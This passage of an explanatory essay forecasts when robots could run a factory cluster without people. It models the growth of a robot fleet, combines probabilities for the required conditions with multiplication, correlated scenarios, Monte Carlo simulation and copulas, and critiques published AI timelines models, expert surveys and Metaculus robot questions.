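If we assume, for example, that H = 6,000, s = 0.2, u = 0.05, B = 2,000 and L = 20,000, then each year the robots build 57 new ones and lose 30 for every 100 in the fleet, so the fleet grows by 27% a year. If this growth is continuous, the doubling time is ln 2 / 0.27, or about 2.6 years, though small changes in the assumptions would change it a lot.

| Change to the example | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
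|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 2.6 years |
| Building takes up half of non-repair work (s = 0.5) | 113% | 7 months |
| A new robot takes 1,000 hours | 84% | 10 months |
| A new robot takes 4,000 hours | −1.5% | Never |
| A robot lasts 10,000 hours | −3% | Never |
| Repairs take up half of all work | 0% | Never |

The fleet grows only if L·s·(1 − u) is greater than B, which means that an average robot builds more than one successor before it wears out. In the example it builds 1.9. The hours worked per year, H, don't appear in this condition. Working around the clock makes a growing fleet grow faster, but it can't save one whose robots wear out before they have replaced themselves. (The formula is slightly harsh on fast-growing fleets, in which most robots are too young to wear out.)

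Nobody has measured B. Agility's plan for 500 staff to build 10,000 robots a year implies about 100 hours per robot, if each person works 2,000 hours a year, but that covers only the work in its own plant. The invented cluster, which also makes the main parts, would use 876 hours per robot. If B is 2,000 hours, that leaves about 1,100 for chips, metals, electricity and a share of the buildings and machines. That share is larger when the fleet grows faster. Forethought points out that if companies normally spread the cost of a factory over ten years, the factory cost per robot is ten times as high for a fleet that doubles every year.

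Parts that people still make set a separate limit. A fleet of a million robots in the example would have the labour to build 570,000 more each year, but today's gearbox output is enough for only 500,000. If people never made more gearboxes, the fleet would stop growing at about 1.7 million robots, when its yearly loss of 30% would equal the 500,000 built. If people increased gearbox output by 10% a year, this single part would limit the fleet to ordinary industrial growth of 10% a year in the long run, no matter how quickly the robots did everything else.

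### The case for doubling in a year

Forethought thinks automating all physical work could make growth much faster. Before robots take over, it expects AI to increase the output of human workers about tenfold by directing their work. Better guidance would roughly double what each worker produces, better organisation would triple what firms produce, and people who lose office jobs would move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers.

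For the robots themselves, Forethought first compares what factories produce with what they cost. In 2022, American manufacturers added value worth almost half of their physical capital. If all of that value had been new factories and machines, their capital could have doubled in about two years. Forethought expects AI planning to shorten this by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

Forethought also estimates how quickly a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns around $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year, and would cover its assumed price of $100,000 in five months. The cost of building new factories in a hurry lengthens the payback time to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in management and design shortens it to about one year. Forethought gives this method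 less weight.

Its conclusion is less firm than the headline figure of about a year suggests, since the appendix ends with "a few years". Still, a doubling in one year isn't absurd. In the formula above, it requires growth of 69%, which the example fleet would reach by spending 35% of its non-repair time on building instead of 20%. The estimate's weak point is the range of things that factories make. Much of the value that American manufacturers add is in products like medicine and food, and a plant that makes shampoo can't switch to machine tools. Both methods also assume that robots can do every job in the chain, so they don't apply while people still do some of those jobs, such as making gearboxes.

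Growth could also speed up. If experience halves B, each robot builds twice as many successors. Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the fleet. If it doubles after every three, and the first doubling of the fleet takes a year, ten doublings would take about 4.4 years instead of the ten they would take at a constant rate. Forethought suggests that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in six weeks. These examples show that physics allows something with a brain to multiply that fast, but not that anyone could build a chip industry that does.

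Todd estimates that converted car factories could make robots in large numbers, even without robots that build robots. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, at roughly 1,500 kilograms each. If companies switched that capacity to 80-kilogram robots and lost half of it in the conversion, they could make close to a billion robots a year, perhaps within five years. Without the car factories, he notes, even doubling every year would take 17 years to get from 10,000 to a billion. Weight is a crude way to compare the two products, because a humanoid has far more joints per kilogram than a car.

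One commenter on LessWrong proposed that output might grow tenfold each year for five years under wartime urgency, and that superintelligent AI could raise production to a billion robots a year within about a year. Todd replied that even the wartime economies had not sustained tenfold growth for that long. The fastest growth in Epoch's cases was 4.65-fold a year, and at that rate it would take seven and a half years to reach a billion robots a year. Any faster forecast depends on how much AI might speed up growth, and there are no past cases of that.

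### Machines that don't look like people

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, has long argued that specialised machines can together make another set of the same machines, even if none can copy itself. Such a system doesn't need machines that walk or have hands. Drexler made this argument about molecular machinery, but it also holds for ordinary workshops, where lathes and milling machines cut parts for other lathes. Forethought makes the same argument about robot factories.

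If he is right, counts of humanoids are a poor measure of progress towards autonomous industry. A gripper on rails needs no gearboxes for hips and knees, so the ceiling of 500,000 humanoids would not apply to it. Forethought expects humanoids to be common at first, because today's equipment suits human bodies, and more efficient designs to replace them later. Another LessWrong commenter estimates that a set of machines a quarter of the usual size could reproduce in five weeks, because machines generally work faster as they get smaller. He assumes software as clever as a human machinist, and nobody has built such a set.

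The record of specialised machines is less encouraging. Robotic arms have been on sale for decades, but their production doubles only about every eight years, partly because engineers have to plan every installation. AI that could design production lines cheaply would remove much of the cost of that planning. This seems a better reason to expect faster growth than any improvement in the legs of humanoid robots.

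### Knowledge that nobody has written down

Lee's objection that thousands of chip plant workers know tricks missing from the textbooks is about tacit knowledge, which is skill that people haven't written down and often can't. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins found that no laboratory he studied had managed to build a new kind of gas laser from written instructions alone. Those that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

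The robot maker AgiBot describes something similar. It told Global Times that building a prototype, designing a product for mass production, and setting up supply chains, quality control and maintenance are "entirely separate challenges". An anonymous commenter on Todd's notes goes further, arguing that the factory itself is rarely the bottleneck, because a car plant depends on a whole region of suppliers, who have suppliers of their own. The commenter adds that complex robots are still hand-made in laboratories, and concludes that mass production is 20 years away. The comment gives no data, and its claim about hand-made robots no longer holds for simpler humanoids, since AgiBot had made its 20,000th robot by September 2026. The point about suppliers does hold, as the gearboxes show.

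Long supply chains slow growth most when each company waits for another to expand before it starts. A robot maker needs gearboxes, the gearbox plant needs grinding machines, and the grinding machine maker needs castings. If four companies each take nine months to expand, and each waits until its customer has finished, the whole chain takes three years, compared with nine months if they all start together. Governments forced companies to coordinate in this way in wartime, yet the American synthetic rubber industry still took four years to grow from almost nothing.

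However, robots may need to learn a task only once. AgiBot's first factory workstation took about four months to set up, and later copies took one to two weeks each, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government. A company can copy one robot's settings to the next instead of training each one as it would a new employee. If this holds for harder jobs, tacit knowledge will delay the first plant of each kind much more than later ones. That suggests growth will start slowly and then speed up, so extrapolating from the early pace would give too pessimistic a forecast.

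### A production estimate for the empty factory

The hypothetical cluster needs about 1,600 robots to fill its 1,000 posts, at 1.6 per post to allow for charging and repair. That is less than two weeks of worldwide humanoid shipments in 2026, and the cluster could make that many in two months at its own rate of 10,000 a year. None of the limits in this section comes close to keeping the cluster from getting them.

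Time is a bigger problem than the number of robots. All the plants must be running with human staff throughout 2039, and robots must fill every post by January 2040. If the cluster has 100 kinds of workstation and 50 teams to set them up, then at AgiBot's pace, setting up the first of each kind would take 8 months in all, and copying those setups to the other 900 posts would take about 6 more. Truly general-purpose robots should need less preparation, but somebody would still have to install them and test the whole line.

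The skill estimate had four successful combinations of starting date and pace, all equally likely. In two of them, the robots become good enough in 2032 and 2035, with more than four years to spare. In the other two, they become good enough only in 2039, with 7 to 11 months to spare. The example assumes a 95% chance of having enough robots installed when there are years to prepare and a 55% chance when there are only months. The production estimate is the average of these, 75%.

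In the late cases, the chance depends on whether the final improvement is in software or in the robots' bodies. If it is in software, the owner can install robots in advance and update them, so 55% is too low. If the robots need new hands, building a hand factory would take most of the remaining time even in China, and the chance would be closer to 20%, which would lower the overall estimate to about 58%.

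## Combining the separate forecasts into one probability

The example now has four estimates for the factory with nobody in it: 50% for skill, 65% for energy and repair, 68% for permission, and 75% for having enough robots installed in time. To combine these into a single probability that somebody completes the year-long run by the end of 2040, a forecaster has to work out how the timing of the conditions fits together and how much they tend to succeed or fail together.

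### The last condition sets the date

The run can start only when all four conditions hold, so the slowest of them decides when it starts. If T is the date on which the run finishes, then

T = max(T_skill, T_repair, T_permission, T_robots) + 1 year

where max means the latest of the four dates. (The formula assumes that a condition stays in place once it holds. Permission may not, and losing it would push T back.)

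The median for the factory therefore can't be earlier than the latest of the medians for the four conditions. Suppose skill has the latest median, with a 50% chance of being ready by 2038. The chance that everything is ready by 2038 then can't be more than 50%. If skill could be ready by then while something else is still missing, the chance is below 50% and the combined median falls after 2038.

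The table shows how far the median moves if each condition has a median of ten years, has the same chance of being met each year, and is independent of the others.

| Number of conditions | Chance that all hold within 10 years | Median wait for the last one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10 years |
| 2 | 25% | 18 years |
| 4 | 6% | 27 years |
| 10 | 0.1% | 39 years |

The waits grow this much because a constant yearly chance leaves a long tail of late dates. They would grow less for a forecaster who was surer of each date.

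Managers of large projects have the same problem. The US Government Accountability Office's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* gives the example of a house that has to pass an electrical test and a plumbing test. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is only 36%, and a third such test lowers this to 22%. The guide also describes a US Coast Guard ship whose preliminary delivery depended on 57 converging lines of work, although a programme review had identified only one risk. Even if each line independently had a 99% chance of being on time, the chance that all 57 would be on time is only 56%.

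When steps have to follow one another, their durations add up. Suppose robots became good enough at the start of 2036 and the owner had installed nothing in advance. At AgiBot's pace, setting up the workstations would take 14 months and the run another 12, so the factory would finish in early 2038. An easy mistake is to add durations that overlap, such as the time to construct a building and the time to install its power line.

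When several routes lead to the same goal, the goal is reached as soon as one of them succeeds. Besides robots, Cotra and Lee discuss tiny self-copying machines as a route to self-sufficient AI. A forecaster might give robots a 40% chance of making AI self-sufficient within ten years, and self-copying machines an independent 15% chance. (These are not Cotra's figures.) The chance that at least one succeeds is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.85, or 49%, which is nearly even odds although each route is less likely on its own.

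A full forecast usually needs all these rules. The forecaster first estimates a date for each route, adding up its steps and allowing for the conditions it must wait for, and then compares the routes.

### When it is safe to multiply

The general rule for four conditions A, B, C and D is

P(all four) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A, B) × P(D | A, B, C)

where the bar means "given that". The estimates for 2040 roughly have this form. The figure for energy and repair assumes that the robots have the skill, the figure for permission assumes skill and repair, and the figure for robots covers only futures in which the skill arrives in time. (It ignores any effect of repair and permission on the number of robots, which should be small for a single site.) Multiplying gives

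0.50 × 0.65 × 0.68 × 0.75 = 0.166

or about 17%.

The estimates often come from different people, so they aren't conditional on one another. Suppose four specialists, all more optimistic than the estimates above, each estimate the chance that one condition holds in time for a run to finish by the end of 2035, without assuming anything about the other three conditions. In this example, they give 60% for skill, 50% for energy and repair, 70% for permission and 50% for enough robots.

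If the conditions are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 10.5%. Without assuming independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0 to 50%. Out of 100 equally likely futures, skill is missing in 40, repair in 50, permission in 30 and robots in 50. Those 170 missing conditions are enough for every future to lack at least one, so the joint probability could be zero. It can't exceed 50%, because repair is adequate in only 50 futures. It reaches 50% if those same 50 futures also have the skill, the permission and the robots.

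### Two worlds with the same averages

To narrow this range, the forecaster has to explain why the conditions might occur together. The simplest way is to imagine two equally likely worlds, a fast one where AI and robotics advance quickly and a slow one where they don't. The percentages for each world are again assumptions.

| Condition | Fast world | Slow world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | 90% | 30% | 60% |
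| Energy and repair | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Permission | 85% | 55% | 70% |
| Enough robots | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All four | 49.0% | 0.7% | 24.8% |

Within each world, the conditions are independent, so the last row is the product of the four above it. The specialists' numbers haven't changed, but the joint probability has risen from 10.5% to 24.8%. Almost 99% of that joint probability comes from the fast world.

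The general rule gives the same answer if the forecaster conditions each probability on the earlier events. If robots have the skill, the fast world is more likely, which raises the chance of adequate repair from 50% to 65%. Given both, the chance of permission is 83%, and given all three, the chance of enough robots is 77%. Multiplying 60%, 65%, 83% and 77% gives 24.8% again, apart from rounding.

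Progress in AI research is the most obvious common cause. Better models could control robots, diagnose their faults and design the factories that make robots. Investment is another, since a boom would pay for training data, test sites and gearbox factories at the same time, and a crash would cut off funding for all three.

War could make some of the conditions more likely and others less likely. It might cut off parts from China, which makes most of the world's humanoids, but wartime governments also order factories to expand and may relax regulations.

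A political reaction could make permission least likely when the technology is moving fastest. Swapping the two permission figures, to 55% in the fast world and 85% in the slow one, keeps the average at 70% but lowers the joint probability from 24.8% to about 16%. A forecaster who knows the conditions are connected therefore still has to decide whether each one makes the others more or less likely.

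### Ten conditions and a 0.4% chance

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) combine estimates for a longer list of steps. They estimate the chance that by 2043 AI will be able to do nearly all valuable human work for less than $25 an hour, a much harder milestone than one factory with no people in it. Each estimate is meant to assume that the earlier steps have succeeded.

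| Step | Chance | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AI learns faster than people do | 40% | 24% |
| Running costs below $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Enough chips and electricity | 46% | 1.1% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.7% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.7% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 0.5% |
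| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.4% |
| No derailment by depressions | 95% | 0.4% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". To get even 10%, the ten would have to be about 79% each. They believe they avoided two errors that could make the result unfair: missing a parallel route, and using probabilities that don't really assume the earlier steps have happened. They did adjust their probabilities, for example by assuming that a world on its way to such AI would build chip plants and power stations far faster than today, but would also face more regulation and a higher risk of war.

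"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" argues in its second step that AI must learn faster than humans, because many skills take people years to learn through feedback. This step may not be necessary, since even if a robot needed ten years to learn a trade, its skills could then be copied to a million others. The last five steps also overlap, since a war could cause a depression and lead to new regulation, but the paper bases its figure for depressions on how often they happen in general, with or without a war.

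Correcting both points, by dropping the second step and assuming that all the derailments occur in the same 30% of futures, raises the result only from 0.4% to about 2%. The running-cost step lowers the total the most, so it is the best place to start for anyone who disagrees with the conclusion. That step depends on their estimate that AI will need about as much computing as a human brain, within a factor of 10,000 either way, and that computers are about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains.

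Splitting a condition too finely causes a similar problem. If a forecaster divides the specialists' 60% for skill into ten separate abilities and gives each 90%, which seems cautious, the product is only 35%. Getting back to 60% would take about 95% for each ability, and few people can tell a 90% chance from a 95% chance. Forecasters can check for this problem by also estimating the whole condition directly and finding out why the two answers differ. Splitting is still useful because it reveals obstacles that nobody had thought of, like most of the 57 lines of work on the Coast Guard's ship.

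### Other ways to satisfy a condition

A list of necessary conditions can also be wrong because one of them has a substitute. Suppose that whenever the specialists' robots lack the skill, there is a 30% chance that a redesigned factory would let clumsier robots do the work. This possibility raises the skill figure from 90% to 93% in the fast world and from 30% to 51% in the slow one. The joint probability rises only from 24.8% to 25.9%, because the slow world is still short of repairs and robots.

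An alternative to the whole plan raises the probability more. Suppose there is an independent 10% chance, in either world, that specialised machines could run the cluster by themselves, with few mobile robots and simple repairs. The total then rises to 32%. About two-thirds of the gain comes from the slow world, where the original plan had almost no chance of working.

Lee would probably say this second route doesn't exist, since he expects specialised machines to keep needing people. If robotics advanced quickly but manufacturers made few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people were still essential. Cotra would count any automation of the supply chain as progress, though she allows that the last tasks might need humanoids or something more exotic. So they disagree about the structure of the forecast as well as its numbers.

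### Simulating thousands of futures

For one deadline and two worlds, a pocket calculator is enough. To get a probability for every date, forecasters usually run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws possible futures at random and counts the results. For the factory it would work like this:

1. Draw a world, fast or slow.
2. For each condition, draw a date from the range that the forecaster considers possible in that world.
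3. Combine the dates, adding the durations of successive steps, taking the latest of the parallel conditions, and taking the earliest of the alternative routes.
4. Write down the finishing date.
5. Repeat 10,000 times.

The share of runs that finish by the end of 2035 is the cumulative probability for 2035. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* describes the same procedure for a house construction schedule, with an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic duration for each job. With 10,000 runs, random error in a result of 25% is usually less than one percentage point. The inputs are far less certain than that, so decimal places in the output are meaningless.

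Common causes of delay are easy to include. GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers* gives each risk its own probability and, if the risk occurs, lengthens every job it affects. In its example of building a house, there is a 30% chance that inspectors are unavailable, which would make the affected work take 1.25 to 2 times as long. This method gave a wider range of finishing dates than separate estimates for each job. One reason to expect this is that independent delays partly cancel out, while a shared cause delays many jobs at once. The method put the chance of finishing by the planned date of 10 February below 1%, and the chance of finishing by 14 April at 70%.

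Forecasters can also link the conditions with a copula. *Copula Processes* (2010) explains that a copula separates the dependence between quantities from their individual distributions. The computer draws a percentile for each condition so that an early percentile for one tends to come with early percentiles for the others. It then looks up the date at that percentile in each condition's own forecast. This leaves the specialists' individual forecasts unchanged.

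The best-known version, the Gaussian copula, takes the percentiles from bell curves with a chosen correlation. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of conditions, the specialists' numbers give about 26%, close to the result for two worlds. But *Neural Inference Functions for Margins for Time Series Copula Models* (2026) warns that a Gaussian copula leaves out the tendency of extreme values to occur together, which the t copula includes. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks used Gaussian copulas to price bundles of loans and underestimated how many borrowers could default at once. The equivalent for robots would be a war that delays every condition by decades. A forecaster who worries about this can use a t copula or, more simply, add a third world.

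### Long waits and never

Waiting times are lopsided because a step that should take two years can't finish more than two years early, but it can easily finish ten years late. Forecasters often model this with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives one step a median of 6 months and an 80% range of 0.8 to 45 months. The average wait under that distribution is about 21 months, more than three times the median.

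Adding up medians is therefore a mistake. Suppose each of two steps is equally likely to take 1, 2 or 9 years. The median for each step is 2 years, and the two medians add up to 4. But five of the nine possible combinations take at least 10 years, so the median for both steps together is 10 years.

A lognormal distribution also assumes that every step finishes eventually. If the forecaster thinks it may not, the chance of never needs a separate number q:

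F(t) = (1 − q) × G(t)

Here G(t) is the probability that the event happens by time t, given that it happens at all, and F(t) is the overall probability that it happens by then. If q is 20%, the top of Lee's range for self-sufficient AI, the overall median is the date at which G reaches 62.5%. If q is above 50%, there is no median because F never reaches 50%.

The simulation treats "never" as an infinitely late date, so the same rules apply. A route fails if any one of its conditions never holds, and a goal with several routes fails only if all of them fail. Small chances of failure therefore add up along a route. If each of the factory's four conditions had an independent 5% chance of never holding, the run would have a 19% chance of never happening. A condition might never hold because it is physically impossible, or because of a permanent ban or a lack of interested owners.

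### What moved the dates in a published simulation

Forecasters of AI progress have published simulations together with their inputs, and these show how much the results depend on choices made before the simulation runs. Lifland and Jurkovic forecast when an AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, but much faster and more cheaply. Their forecast supported AI 2027, a widely read scenario about superintelligence. The forecast assumes no war, pandemic or deliberate slowdown, so it has no equivalent of the permission condition.

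One model extends the trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. A second model adds up the time needed to cross a series of gaps between a benchmark and real work. Its draws are correlated because the same difficulties could affect several gaps. In April 2025 the second model gave a median of 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's, and 2032 with inputs from the forecasting company FutureSearch.

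The shape of the trend mattered as much. In the simpler model, AI starts with tasks of 15 minutes, and that length doubles every 4.5 months. Lifland's median requirement for a superhuman coder was tasks of ten working years, or about 16 doublings. At a constant pace this takes about 6 years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, as in a version to which they gave almost equal weight, it takes about 3. (Neither figure includes any speed-up from AI doing AI research.)

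The pseudonymous physicist titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, pointed out that the faster curve behaves oddly. Each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, so infinitely many fit into 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months. An AI that started with tasks of 15 nanoseconds would reach ten working years only about 8 months later than one that started at 15 minutes. When a Reddit user ran the full simulation starting from 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date was still in mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. The measured starting value had much less influence on the forecast than the 10% figure, for which titotal found little justification.

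Lifland and Jurkovic argued for the curve because the step from one-month to two-month tasks may be easier than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. That is plausible, but it doesn't justify 10% in particular. Lifland later treated the figure as uncertain and revised other parts of the model.

| Change | Effect on the median |
|---|---|
| Better treatment of diminishing returns to research, May 2025 | 13 months later in the trend model, 8 in the gaps model |
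| Correcting a programming error in the gaps model | About 9 months later |
| Replacing the whole model, December 2025 | About 3 to 5 years later |
| Using a constant doubling time in the new model | 5 years later, with one forecaster's inputs |

The last two rows come from *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which introduced the replacement. The model's developers say that improving it changed their views more than the new evidence did. The forecast from an older simulation, Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model, changed with its inputs. The original settings gave 2040 for artificial general intelligence, but newer data on computing and algorithms gave the late 2020s or early 2030s.

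In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa counts 33 parameters in the December model. One of them, which controls whether doublings get easier, can by itself move the date for fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049. He built a model with 8 parameters that leaves this one out. It gives a median of 2032 for automating 99% of AI research, and he concludes that the larger model's results hold up fairly well in a simpler one. This is only modest support, because he took many of his inputs from other AI timelines models, so the results were likely to be similar.

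Kwa also ran a sensitivity analysis, changing one input at a time while the others varied as before. Only two inputs made much difference: how quickly further software improvements get harder to find, and how much better AI must become to automate the next share of the work. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* does something similar for Davidson's model by running 10,000 samples twice, the second time with a more aggressive assumption about how much computing it takes to automate every task. The same test would be useful for robot forecasts, for example to see whether changing the share of breakdowns that robots can fix moves the date by months or decades.

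### Giving weight to rival models

To show how little the data constrain forecasts, titotal drew six curves that all arguably fit the record of AI task lengths up to 2025. Their predictions for when the superhuman coder will arrive range from less than a year away to never. He endorses none of them, and thinks a model should have strong reasons behind it or match past data well before anyone bases decisions on it. The AI Futures team agrees that many of its model's inputs are guesses, but argues that a model at least lets others see and change them. Both points are fair, and together they suggest using a simulation mainly to find which assumptions matter.

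A forecaster who can't choose between models can give each a weight:

P(t) = w₁P₁(t) + w₂P₂(t) + … + wₙPₙ(t)

Each model's weight is the forecaster's probability that it is the right one to use, and the weights add up to 1. If one model gives a 90% chance of arrival by 2035 and another gives 10%, equal weights give a combined probability of 50%. Averaging the probabilities is better than averaging the dates, because a date such as 2032 can't be averaged with "never".

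Ideally, each model's weight would depend on how well it would have predicted the past. Kwa doubts that he can test his model this way, because AI automated hardly any AI research before 2025. Models of robot production are easier to test, since each quarter brings new shipment figures.

The combined forecast should also give some weight to the possibility that all the models are wrong. The December model's median for fully automated coding was late 2030, but Lifland moved his own to mid-2032, mainly because of mistakes he might not have found and a possible shortage of training data. He also moved the 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085. His colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept a 6% chance that artificial general intelligence still won't exist in 2050.

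The history of earlier machines gives the empty factory a 25% chance of a completed run by the end of 2040, and the four conditions give it 17%. The history includes the effects of obstacles that nobody thought to list, but most of it comes from vehicles that had to win over the public. The conditions fit the factory better but depend on a long series of assumed percentages. Weighting the two models equally gives about 21%.

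## Comparing the result with expert surveys and forecasting platforms

The example gives the empty factory a 21% chance of a completed run by the end of 2040. Other people's forecasts can show whether that is out of line, provided the forecaster settled on 21% before looking at them, since people tend to shift their estimates towards a number they have already seen. Nobody seems to have published a forecast for this exact milestone, so every comparison has to allow for the difference between this milestone and the event the other forecast covers.

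If one event can't happen without another, it can't be the more likely of the two. The cluster can't run without people unless robots can do all its physical work, so the probability that it runs without people can't be higher than the probability that robots can do that work. If machines could do every job in the world, they could also do the jobs in the cluster, so the probability that robots can do the cluster's physical work must be at least as high as the probability that machines can do every job.

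### Thousands of researchers, two ways of asking

The longest-running survey of AI researchers began in 2016. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, introduces its fourth edition. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 editions and gives the fullest account of the method. In October 2023, 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part.

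Each respondent estimated when machines could do four tasks from a list of 39. Most of the tasks are mental, but the physical ones include folding laundry, assembling LEGO from instructions, wiring a house, and beating human runners in a five-kilometre race through city streets with a two-legged robot. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-resourced laboratories could get a machine to do it within a year if it chose to. This standard is much closer to a laboratory demonstration than to a paid service.

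Respondents to the survey by Grace and colleagues gave at least a 50% chance that automating laundry would be feasible within ten years. That forecast looks likely to be right, since robots already fold towels for paying customers. Grace and colleagues plotted house wiring alongside surgery, on a chart with a much longer time scale.

Half of the respondents estimated the chance of each milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The others estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The two formats should produce the same forecast, but for machines that outperform humans at every task, the chance reached 50% after 34 years among people given the years and after 17 among people given the probabilities. Grace and colleagues combine both groups in the dates they publish.

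### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

The survey has two questions about machines surpassing people at all work. In the first, unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and in the second, machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions cover physical work, and respondents are instructed to consider what is feasible and ignore whether anybody adopts it.

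| Event | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines outperform humans at every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Machines could do every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The 50% dates for every task and every occupation are 69 years apart. This is surprising because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task should be able to do all or nearly all occupations. There was also a gap in the first survey, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which put full automation of labour 122 years away. The gap narrowed to 56 years in the fourth edition. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation.

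Grace and colleagues say they don't know what accounts for the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks came with an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and respondents also had to name an occupation that they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a difficult job first probably leads people to give a later date. "Task" may also suggest something short and well defined, like moving a box, while "occupation" suggests a whole working day, including unexpected problems. If so, the later date partly reflects Lee's view that robots will do most of a job long before they can do all of it.

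Whatever the cause, wording changed the date by 69 years, while a year of news that included the launch of ChatGPT changed it by 13 years on one question and 48 on the other. A forecaster who quotes only 2047, or only 2116, as the date AI experts expect is giving a date that depends heavily on which question they were asked.

Forecasts for physical and mental jobs have also moved in opposite directions since 2016. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later 50% dates for truck drivers, surgeons and shop assistants than respondents in 2016 did, but an earlier date for AI researchers.

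### Who answers, and who doesn't

None of the six venues specialises in robotics. Most respondents know how neural networks learn, and probably few have experience repairing machinery. They are a reasonable group to ask for forecasts of robots' skill, but there is no particular reason to trust them over engineers on repair or factory building.

Response rates have fallen from 21% in 2016 to 15% in 2023 and 10% in 2024. AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that this is normal for a survey sent to so many people. The organisers pay respondents, send reminders and describe the topic vaguely so that people with strong opinions about AI are not much more likely to take part. They found that people who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected powerful AI sooner, so a balanced sample would give slightly earlier dates. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies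 are probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. On the other hand, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, notes that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts treats the results as rough estimates.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a standing panel of AI experts, has asked different groups identical questions. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives each group's estimate of when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median year for a 50% chance was 2030 among experts, 2028 among superforecasters (people with excellent records on earlier forecasting questions) and 2037 among the public, a nine-year spread despite identical wording. These forecasts are relevant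 to how soon AI could plan and supervise a factory, which Cotra and Lee mostly agree about, but hardly relevant to robots' motors and hands.

Wording has also caused problems for the panel. For some questions, panellists predict what share of the panel will later choose a particular description of the world. According to a comment under Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute corrected a report that had presented one such answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid AI progress. The average expert had predicted that 23% of panellists would say in 2030 that progress had been rapid. An expert could give that answer while thinking rapid progress impossible, if they were certain that 23% of panellists would say it had happened anyway.

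### Robot questions on Metaculus and Manifold

Metaculus is a website where anyone can make forecasts and later be scored on them. Denain and Rivière released a series of questions about robots there alongside their study of production. The table gives estimates from that series as of 15 October 2026.

| Question | Estimate | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| When can robots on sale build IKEA furniture on their own? | 21 November 2029 | 32 |
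| When can robots on sale build a personal computer on their own? | 12 February 2030 | 23 |
| When can general-purpose robots build a small house on their own? | August 2032 | 16 |
| Will anyone launch a $500 billion project to scale up robot manufacturing before 2031? | 60% | 21 |
| What share of high-precision gearbox shipments will Chinese makers have by the end of 2030? | 67.3% | 11 |

These dates are early. According to Epoch AI's review, robots had demonstrated only parts of IKEA assembly by the start of 2026. If a product that could do the whole task went on sale by late 2029, the step from partial demonstrations to a commercial product would have taken under four years, much less time than in any of Brooks's examples.

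They also come from very few people. If the 16 people who forecast the robot-built house were a random sample of a larger crowd, we could be fairly confident only that the crowd's median lies between their fourth-earliest and fourth-latest dates, which could easily be a decade apart. But they aren't a random sample, since people who expect robots soon are more likely to find such questions interesting. Many have presumably read the Epoch study, so their agreement with it would not be independent support.

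More people have answered a Metaculus question about whether a cheap general-purpose robot will arrive before 2030. On 21 July 2026, 112 forecasters put the probability at 74%, up from 45% in October 2025. The robot must be on sale, be general-purpose, learn from video and cost less than $20,000. The conditions don't require reliability, so a cheap humanoid that learns a chore from one clip but fails at it a third of the time might count. One of the listed reasons for a higher forecast is uncertainty about the resolution criteria, so the 74% partly reflects how generously forecasters expect the question to be interpreted.

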